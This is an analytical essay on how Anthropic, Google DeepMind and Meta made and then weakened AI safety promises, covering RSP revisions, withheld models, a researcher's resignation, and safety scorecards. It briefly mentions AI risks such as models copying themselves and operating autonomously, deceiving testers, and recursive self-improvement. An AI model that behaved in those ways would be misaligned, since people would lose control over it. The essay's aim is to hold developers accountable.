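Anthropic's seven co-founders all came from OpenAI, most of them around the end of 2020. They included Dario Amodei, who had run research there, his sister Daniela, who is now Anthropic's president, and Jack Clark, who had objected to Brockman's plan to play governments off against one another. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei rejected two common explanations for the split, Microsoft's investment and OpenAI's turn towards selling products. He had helped to build and sell GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. He said he left because it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when you could pursue your own with people you trust.

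Amodei also distrusted Altman. The technology news site The Information profiled Amodei in the summer of 2026. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of the profile, describes his long-standing worry that Altman and OpenAI would control the most powerful AI. At OpenAI he wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and gave colleagues printed copies. Before OpenAI started training GPT-3, his safety team worried that the model might turn out to be AGI, which delayed Microsoft's first $1 billion by months. If the profile is right, Amodei had these worries before he had his own company to promote.

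His alarm doesn't explain why he went on to build the technology that alarmed him. In 2015, Altman had justified building it by arguing that OpenAI would be a better winner than Google. Anthropic starts from the same premise, but its case depends much more on how a company can change its competitors.

### The argument and its weak points

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out the reasoning that led to the company's founding. He does not number his premises, but the argument needs four:

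1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. Careful developers at the front make it less dangerous.
3. A leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices.
4. These gains outweigh the harm the company does by speeding everyone up.

Altman made a similar prediction to Musk, that somebody would build powerful AI anyway, and every laboratory founded on that prediction has helped it come true. Even if somebody was bound to build it eventually, it might have taken much longer without competition from Anthropic. Critics add that Amodei makes a pause less likely whenever he tells the public it can't happen. A commenter on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) wrote that frontier developers have a responsibility to create the political will for a pause by telling the public that one is possible and desirable.

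Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, and he doesn't want to lose the medical and economic benefits. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, wrote early in 2026 that he had seen roughly no political appetite for slowing AI down immediately. By that autumn, Amodei was asking governments to help set the pace of AI, though not to halt it.

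Amodei thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on how developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that the chance is fixed, as in a roll of dice. A careful company's systems might also help defend against those of careless companies. He writes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. The Information's profile reports that he has also put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25%. The two estimates are consistent only if he expects many people to make the wrong choices.

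Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this view without arguing for it. Mowshowitz calls it the "operational excellence" theory, which holds that a well-run, moderately cautious company can develop AI safely. Good management may not be enough if nobody yet knows how to control an AI much smarter than people. Amodei replies that he believes safe development is possible and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Outsiders have to rely on the company's own judgment about when to stop.

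Anthropic calls its influence on rivals the "race to the top". Amodei says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Whenever a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can sometimes apply similar pressure. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give rivals a false idea of what researchers care about.

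The best evidence that Anthropic can influence its rivals is the spread of safety frameworks. In a post about its own framework, Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months of its first version. California, New York and the European Union later began to require such documents. Anthropic deserves some of the credit, but it took the idea from Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and from ARC Evals, a testing group since renamed METR. Publishing a framework also demands fairly little of a company. It is much less clear that a rival would copy a more demanding step, such as stopping work for six months.

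Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension" in leading, because a leader can pull others upward with more force but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has started two races at once. It is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and its competitors feel pressure to join both. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks Anthropic's standard of safety is "still woefully inadequate". He also points to Amodei's admission that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Anthropic could perhaps have had much of the good influence from second place while doing less to speed up the field.

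Amodei answers that a company accelerates the race less when it is behind, and that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy". The record can't settle this, because nobody knows how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved, or how careful they would have been, if Anthropic had never existed. He has a plausible mechanism and some examples of influence, but no measurement of the acceleration to compare them with.

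### The company that was not going to lead

Several people who follow AI safety closely remember Anthropic describing a much more modest plan. Ruben Bloom, who works on the discussion forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company "commits to not push the frontier", and gave this as a reason to worry less. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that many people told him similar things. The company's early behaviour fits these memories. *Time* reported in 2024 that Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in mid-2022 and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 then started one.

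Mowshowitz thought that by early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model and its programming tool Claude Code were "very clearly the frontier". Anthropic's defenders answered that the company had never promised to stay behind the frontier. Mowshowitz accepts that it may not have, strictly speaking, but he argues that Anthropic should have known people were choosing jobs and deciding whom to support based on the impression that it had. He saw no sign of anyone correcting that impression.

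Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, concedes that the evidence for this promise is mostly private. Some employees very probably did give the assurance, since so many people recall it, but an employee's assurance is not company policy. When Habryka complained to Anthropic staff that the company had broken its word, they told him to judge it by a different, written promise.

### What Anthropic promised about pausing

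Anthropic (2023) put the promise in writing in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published on 19 September of that year. The RSP uses AI Safety Levels, modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, the company's best model at the time, was at level 2, which covers systems with early signs of dangerous abilities. Level 3 covers models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or that show early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone.

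Each level required safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. Before releasing one, it had to show that experts attacking the model couldn't get seriously dangerous help from it. Anthropic would test for the next level every time the effective computing power used to train a model grew fourfold, and also every three months. If the safeguards weren't ready, it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

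In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting a British government proposal, Anthropic described this commitment to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of rules it was adopting "unilaterally". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. The policy had one exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe, and Anthropic would consult governments before using it. In a footnote, Anthropic added that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

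The second version, in October 2024, was more flexible. Anthropic now tested at least every six months, and it stopped treating some early signs of autonomy as automatic triggers for stronger safeguards. It also admitted to a few lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late. Anthropic kept its promise to pause but changed its position on competitors. By version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a footnote that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to admit how dangerous the situation was and press the American government to act.

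Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, removed "sophisticated" insiders, meaning employees with real access to the weights, from the list of thieves that level 3 security had to stop. Anthropic called the change minor and explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting round a model's restrictions, not from theft by a few employees. That may be right, but Anthropic still loosened the security standard in the same month it first had to meet it, when it switched on its level 3 safeguards.

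On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its whole safety policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, calls this the most significant update so far. Four smaller revisions followed, ending with version 3.4 in July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

| Version | On pausing | On competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic commits to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fall behind | A rival's dangerous model does not excuse Anthropic's own |
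| 2.2, May 2025 | "We will pause training" until the required security is in place | If a rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own |
| 3.4, July 2026 | No general commitment, though Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" | Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant rivals have strong safeguards |

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

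Anthropic's remaining promise to delay applies in two situations, both involving models that can more or less automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained. The promise does not apply in the situation people worry about most, a close race against at least one careless rival.

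Anthropic added a requirement that it publish a Risk Report on the dangers of its models every three to six months. It must also publish a list of safety goals and publicly grade itself against them. At least 200 employees must see each Risk Report without redactions. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This rule partly fills the gap that Kevin Frazier found in Anthropic's governance, but the board can change the policy after consulting the Trust.

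### Why Anthropic changed it, and whether it broke a promise

Anthropic gave several reasons for changing its safety policy. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they didn't. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models exist by the time such trials finish. Governments had also moved slowly. The safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone, since researchers at the RAND think tank had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

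The last reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Anthropic was founded to resist race dynamics, but it blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation for weakening its safety commitment, in a statement to Business Insider quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

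Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic "importantly broke promises" that people had relied on. He wrote that from then on there would be "no commitments, only statements of intent". But he credited the company for announcing the change openly before it had to choose between its policy and a new model.

Habryka gives the most specific evidence. He says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. He also saved a public exchange in which someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Hubinger also thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on that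 forecast, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0%.

Hubinger now says he was right about where the lines were and never claimed that Anthropic could not move them. He adds that RSPs were always meant to lead to regulation, which he now thinks extremely unlikely. Karnofsky, who argued for the new policy, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. He says he always expected drastic revisions, and an earlier report of his did suggest escape clauses for companies whose rivals ignored the rules. Another commenter noted that Karnofsky and Amodei both stood to become extremely rich when Anthropic went public. That is a good reason to check their claims against the documents.

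The documents mostly support the critics. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that a competitor's recklessness was no excuse, and in 2026 it gave competition as a reason for dropping the pause. The company had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and it followed its own procedure for doing so. But a promise to stop is a weak constraint if the company can withdraw it on reaching the stopping point, and Anthropic's staff had told people it was a strong one. Habryka himself thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he thinks the company should face consequences for having made the promise.

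### Claude Mythos

Mowshowitz published his criticism on 1 April 2026. He promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever made a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. The same month, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was so good at hacking. The company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

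According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Amodei later disclosed that Anthropic had finished training a Mythos-level model in February. The company dropped its general promise to pause that same month, but no public evidence connects the two events. Even if they were connected, Anthropic didn't rush the model out. It kept the model from the public for about four months, although its policy no longer contained the promise.

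People who distrust the company had other explanations. One was that calling a product too dangerous to sell is excellent advertising, particularly for a company about to offer shares to the public. Another was that choosing who may use the product gives the company power. Dresser made much the same charges in a memo at OpenAI that April. According to The Information's profile, the chief executives of Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta have all criticised Amodei, directly or indirectly, for holding too much power, being too gloomy about AI or exaggerating the danger of open models. Most of these critics also have products to sell, and open models compete with Anthropic's.

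Anthropic had some reason to be cautious about Mythos, which is evidence against the claim that the release was only marketing. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, and the evidence did not support every impressive claim about the model.

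Anthropic's 2023 policy had already listed "tiered access" for vetted users as a way to handle a model with dangerous abilities, more than two years before the company had Mythos to advertise. This makes caution the more likely explanation for restricting access to Mythos. It doesn't answer the complaint about gatekeeping, because Anthropic chose which organisations got a head start in repairing their software while everyone else had to wait.

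### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, in a post reproduced in Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives*. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

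He was particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems with less and less human help. He expected them to soon be superhuman and able to "hack anything", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He also said the two companies were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly, and called on other employees to rethink their work.

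Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That removes one common explanation for dramatic warnings from inside the industry, which is that they are advertising meant to raise the value of the speaker's shares. It doesn't make him right about the danger, and his charge was about the race as a whole, not about a particular rule that Anthropic had broken.

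OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's alignment lead, who is responsible for research on making AI do what people intend, echoed Coxon's concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution for such powerful systems. This source is an AI-written summary in a database of incidents, so the lead's exact wording may have been more guarded. That autumn, Amodei held that the industry must slow down but should not stop. He and Coxon therefore agreed about much of the danger, but disagreed about whether a responsible person could go on building the technology.

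Anthropic's employees are freer to say such things than OpenAI's were before 2024. Under the RSP, the company may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. So the silence of Coxon's colleagues is slightly better evidence that they disagree with him than silence at OpenAI was then. But employees who are due to receive a lot of stock still have a financial reason to keep quiet.

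### What has Anthropic given up?

The argument over Anthropic's sincerity intensified in October 2026, when someone leaked a draft of a federal AI bill the company was promoting. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that the bill would override stricter state laws while making it hard for the federal government to stop a dangerous system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing", given how much state law it would have displaced.

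Calvin then listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year. As 凤凰网 retells it, they included ordering $500 billion of computing power, secretly setting up a team to design its own chips, letting Claude do 26% of the company's internal research and development, and quietly changing its safety commitments. He thought that if OpenAI had done the same, Anthropic's employees would call it proof that their rival cared only about winning.

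The test was fair, and most of the items on the list are things a company does when it wants to build the most powerful AI first. Anthropic announced the February rewrite in a long post explaining its reasons, so "quietly" is an unfair description of it. The word better fits the 2025 change to the rules on insiders, which Anthropic made by amending a footnote.

Amodei replied the same week with nine decisions of his own that he said had lost Anthropic money or part of its lead. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports two of them, holding back Mythos for four months and refusing to serve companies under Chinese control. Amodei repeated the general claim in his November essay, writing that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead".

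Some of this is easy to believe. Anthropic could have sold Mythos to the public in the spring, and four months is a long delay in this industry. If the model really was seven months ahead of the trend, Anthropic lost more than half of that lead by waiting, although being ahead of the trend is not quite the same as being ahead of OpenAI. Anthropic also lost customers by turning away Chinese-controlled firms, but this is weaker evidence of sacrifice because it kept Claude from potential competitors and suited the American government's policy. Its refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms is probably better evidence, since it put Anthropic in open conflict with its own government.

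Mowshowitz accepts part of Amodei's claim. He finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes constrained by circumstances that outsiders can't easily see. He writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Outsiders also can't check how much money Anthropic gave up, because they don't know what it would have earned by acting differently, but its revenue kept rising fast.

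These decisions also cost much less than the pause in training that Anthropic promised in 2023, when it said it would arrange its finances so that it could survive one. That financial commitment is missing from the governance commitments in the 2026 policy, and the company has since taken on enormous obligations to pay for chips and data centers. Anthropic could afford to keep one model off the market for four months while selling the others, but paying for all those chips would be far harder during a year in which it trained nothing new.

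## Google and Meta: promises made and withdrawn

Google and Meta pay for their AI research mostly from advertising profits. Either company could survive a year without training a new model, while Anthropic might not. Both have still weakened their safety promises, so a shortage of money can't fully explain why companies go back on them.

### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor who was not privy to the negotiations, told the Oxford Martin School that, as far as he knew, Google had not made the best financial offer. He said DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board to oversee the laboratory's work.

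The promise was apparently in a contract as well. 9to5Google, drawing on a report in The Economist's magazine *1843*, describes an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that stopped Google from taking DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally and gave the board sole control of any AGI DeepMind might build. On paper, this was a stronger protection than anything OpenAI's founders worked out the following year. But the contract and the board's membership were private, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the board ever did anything. It was rumoured to include all three DeepMind founders.

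DeepMind was more open about a second board, which oversaw its work with British hospitals. Its members were publicly known and included the editor of *The Lancet*. They planned to meet four times a year and publish their findings. The board closed after Google took over DeepMind's health team.

DeepMind's founders spent years asking for more independence. They suggested a partial spinout, or the kind of legal structure that nonprofits use. The Verge Today, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives their reasoning: a single corporation shouldn't control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Google had been covering DeepMind's large losses since 2014 and wanted something to sell. In late April 2021 its parent, Alphabet, called off the talks, according to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*

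Hassabis told his staff this on a video call. He also told them that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research, as Fudzilla (2021) reported. Google responded that Suleyman sat on this board, and DeepMind added that its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, would join. Neither reply addressed the founders' original concern, because Suleyman had moved to Google by then and Ibrahim worked for a company Google owned.

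It is unclear whether Google broke its word, because nobody has published the 2014 agreement and the founders may have agreed to give it up. Tallinn says they sold the company to get an overseer that Google did not control, and they lost that overseer.

Hassabis himself gained influence in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put him in charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. He leads the development of Google's frontier models, but Google has not made clear whether he could block a release that Sundar Pichai wanted. The company's safety framework used to name three internal councils that would review such decisions, but the September 2025 version mentions only an "appropriate governance function".

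### The weapons pledge

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018 after thousands of its employees objected to Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. It also decided not to renew the contract. The principles listed things the company would not build, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. Google did not promise to avoid military work altogether. Pichai said at the time that it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity.

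Google removed the list in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the company's reasons in a blog post. They argued that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should win it, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. The post did not list what Google had removed.

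Google made its pledge in 2018 despite the geopolitical competition then, though the argument about democracies is serious and many people with no financial stake would agree with it. A commitment to respect widely accepted principles of human rights leaves far more room for interpretation than a commitment not to build weapons. Axios confirmed that by the spring of 2026 Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose", on terms much like those Anthropic had refused.

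Google's competitors Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also dropped earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the world's most capable model, without a safety report. Ten months earlier, at the AI summit in Seoul, it had signed promises that included reporting publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) was early to point out the apparent conflict.

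Google first answered that the model was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a report when the model was ready for full production. But a few days earlier, Google had offered the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, and written on X that it wanted to get it into more hands "asap".

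TIME found that Google published a short report, with only a brief section on safety, 22 days after the release. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. Google said outside testers had been involved but didn't name them.

That August 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, organised the letter. Joseph Miller, who runs its British branch, told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working". The signatories, who included the former defence secretary Des Browne, wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish its safety results on a fixed timetable and to name its outside testers.

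Google replied that it was honouring the Seoul commitments and that its models go through "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", the British government's AI Security Institute. It also named three private testing companies. But Google told TIME that the institute had received the model only after the public did, so the institute's work could not have influenced the decision to release it.

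PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* makes two charges against Google, the second stronger than the first. The first is that Google violated the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment. This is debatable, because Google says it did assess them, and the Seoul text asks companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The second concerns a promise to explain how "external actors, such as governments" take part in testing. Fortune's reporters asked Google in April whether the British institute had tested the model, and Google didn't answer. Google broke this promise and took about five months to put that right.

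As far as anyone knows, the delay caused no harm. Google found in its own tests that the model was below its danger thresholds. But the public learned this a month after people started using the model, and the same delay with a more dangerous system would have been much worse.

Google's rivals had similar lapses. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) notes that Meta's report on its Llama 4 model was about as thin, and that OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool. Miller told TIME that PauseAI chose Google because DeepMind was nearby, in London.

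### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis has since proposed that outsiders test AI models before their release. In his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he writes that AI companies are in an intense commercial and geopolitical race and that progress is "outpacing our understanding of the technology". He wants the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. The securities industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

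In the AI version, the body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them as models improved. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt. At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier-class models for review "up to 30 days before release". Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. They would start with tests developed in consultation with the companies and later write their own secret tests, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

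Once the process was shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass before it could be sold in the United States. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis thinks the body would need top researchers and a lot of computing power, so most of its money would come from the industry.

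Hassabis said he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year and that the leaders of the other main laboratories broadly agreed, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Several praised the idea in public, including Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to Peers' *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*.

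The companies that the body would police approve of the plan, perhaps because they think it is good, or perhaps because they think they could live with it. Dario Amodei wanted a tougher regulator, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares to the Federal Aviation Administration. It would be a government agency with the power to block model releases from its first day. Under Hassabis's plan, nobody could block a release until the voluntary stage ended, and he gives no date for that. "Up to 30 days" is also a maximum, so a company could comply by handing over its model the night before release.

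Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), published two weeks earlier, recommends accepting the common standards that AI companies proposed to a G7 meeting, provided that governments and civil society help write them and somebody can enforce them. Hassabis's plan partly meets these conditions, since federal agencies would oversee the body and its tests would eventually be compulsory. But the industry would still pay the testers' salaries, which is a familiar route to regulatory capture.

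The compulsory version of this plan would have stopped Google from releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in the United States in March 2025 until outsiders had tested it. That is some evidence that Hassabis is sincere about the plan, although it would bind Google's competitors just as much.

### Meta closes its models

Meta's best-known promise was about who would control AI. For years it released the weights of its Llama models, so that anyone could download, change and run them on their own machines. In a July 2024 manifesto, Mark Zuckerberg argued that this was good for the world, partly because it would stop a few companies from controlling AI. He said it was also good for Meta, because the company would never depend on a rival's closed technology and, since its business wasn't selling access to models, would lose little revenue by giving them away.

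In April 2026, 21 months later, Meta launched Muse Spark, its first closed frontier model. *The cynicism of the AI giants* (2026), a column in the Catalan newspaper Ara, argues that this abandoned what Zuckerberg had preached as a moral obligation. It reports that Meta's shares rose almost 10%, even though a Meta executive conceded that the model was not yet as capable as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

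In July 2025 Zuckerberg had already written that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened. That caution is reasonable, because a company can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, but it is a less convincing explanation for keeping Muse Spark closed. By Meta's own account the model trailed products that were already on sale, so a customer could probably do more with a rival's model. A commercial motive fits at least as well, because Meta was by then spending enormous sums on AI and giving the results to competitors had become expensive.

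Zuckerberg still says he opposes concentrated control. In late July 2026 he presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future run by a handful of companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. That week Meta signed a letter supporting open weights, as did Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

But wide access to a closed model is different from open release. Zuckerberg's argument shifted from who holds the technology in 2024 to who gets to use it in 2026. Someone who has downloaded Llama can keep using it even if Meta disapproves, goes bankrupt or changes its prices, but a Muse Spark user depends on Meta's permission. A billion such users would leave Zuckerberg with more power over AI.

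In September, when Amodei and Altman were both calling for the industry to slow down together, Zuckerberg opposed the idea (Associated Press, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, ABC News, 2026). This at least is consistent with what he wrote in July. Anyone who thinks the main danger is a few gatekeepers has reason to distrust an agreement that lets the largest AI companies jointly set the pace for everyone. But Meta was also behind, and a slowdown could have made it harder to catch up.

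### What the companies promised governments

Google and Meta have both signed two broader sets of promises. In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including both of them. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised to have people attack their models to find flaws (red-teaming) and to share information about risks. They also agreed to protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report problems, label AI-generated content, publish their models' capabilities and limits, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The promises were to last until regulations covered the same issues.

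The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) went further. Sixteen companies agreed to them in May 2024, and the number later grew to 20. Each promised to define thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the most demanding line, a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot keep the risk below the thresholds.

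*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented Google's first framework four days before the Seoul commitments came out. When the deadline passed, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to meet every part of the promise. Twelve companies eventually published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM and Samsung published something less than a full framework.

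### Three scorecards

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the first set of promises. The researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed about three-quarters of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements. The companies' average score was 53%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero for protecting their model weights.

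In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the 12 frameworks that came out of the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. They set a high bar on purpose, but calculated that a company could reach 54% just by matching its best-performing peer on each criterion. SaferAI had helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third with 24%. The team published its reasoning for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

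For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, seven outside experts assessed nine companies' testing, safety frameworks, governance, openness, record of harm and plans for controlling AI far more capable than today's, so the grades reflect much more than promises. The experts used 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June, including five companies' answers to a questionnaire. Each expert gave letter grades in the areas they knew, with no fixed weights, and the institute averaged the grades.

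The table shows the companies that appear on at least two of the scorecards.

| Company | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | Written safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall safety grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
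| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

The other companies that made promises to the White House were IBM (53%), Salesforce (50%), Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI (37% each) and Apple (13%). Besides G42, SaferAI's team scored Magic (11%) and Naver (10%). The institute's experts gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D− and failed DeepSeek and Mistral.

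Google's results vary because the three groups measured different things. Google comes third on both the White House list and the institute's, helped by its safety research and testing. SaferAI, which assessed only the written frameworks, placed Google just below Meta because it gave little credit for conditional language. For example, Google had once written that it would update its safety arguments as threats changed, but now wrote that it may do so "if deemed necessary".

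Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's index after publishing a fuller framework. Its written whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, but the experts marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

On the most serious question, how companies plan to keep control of much more powerful systems, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause when a model came close to a danger threshold.

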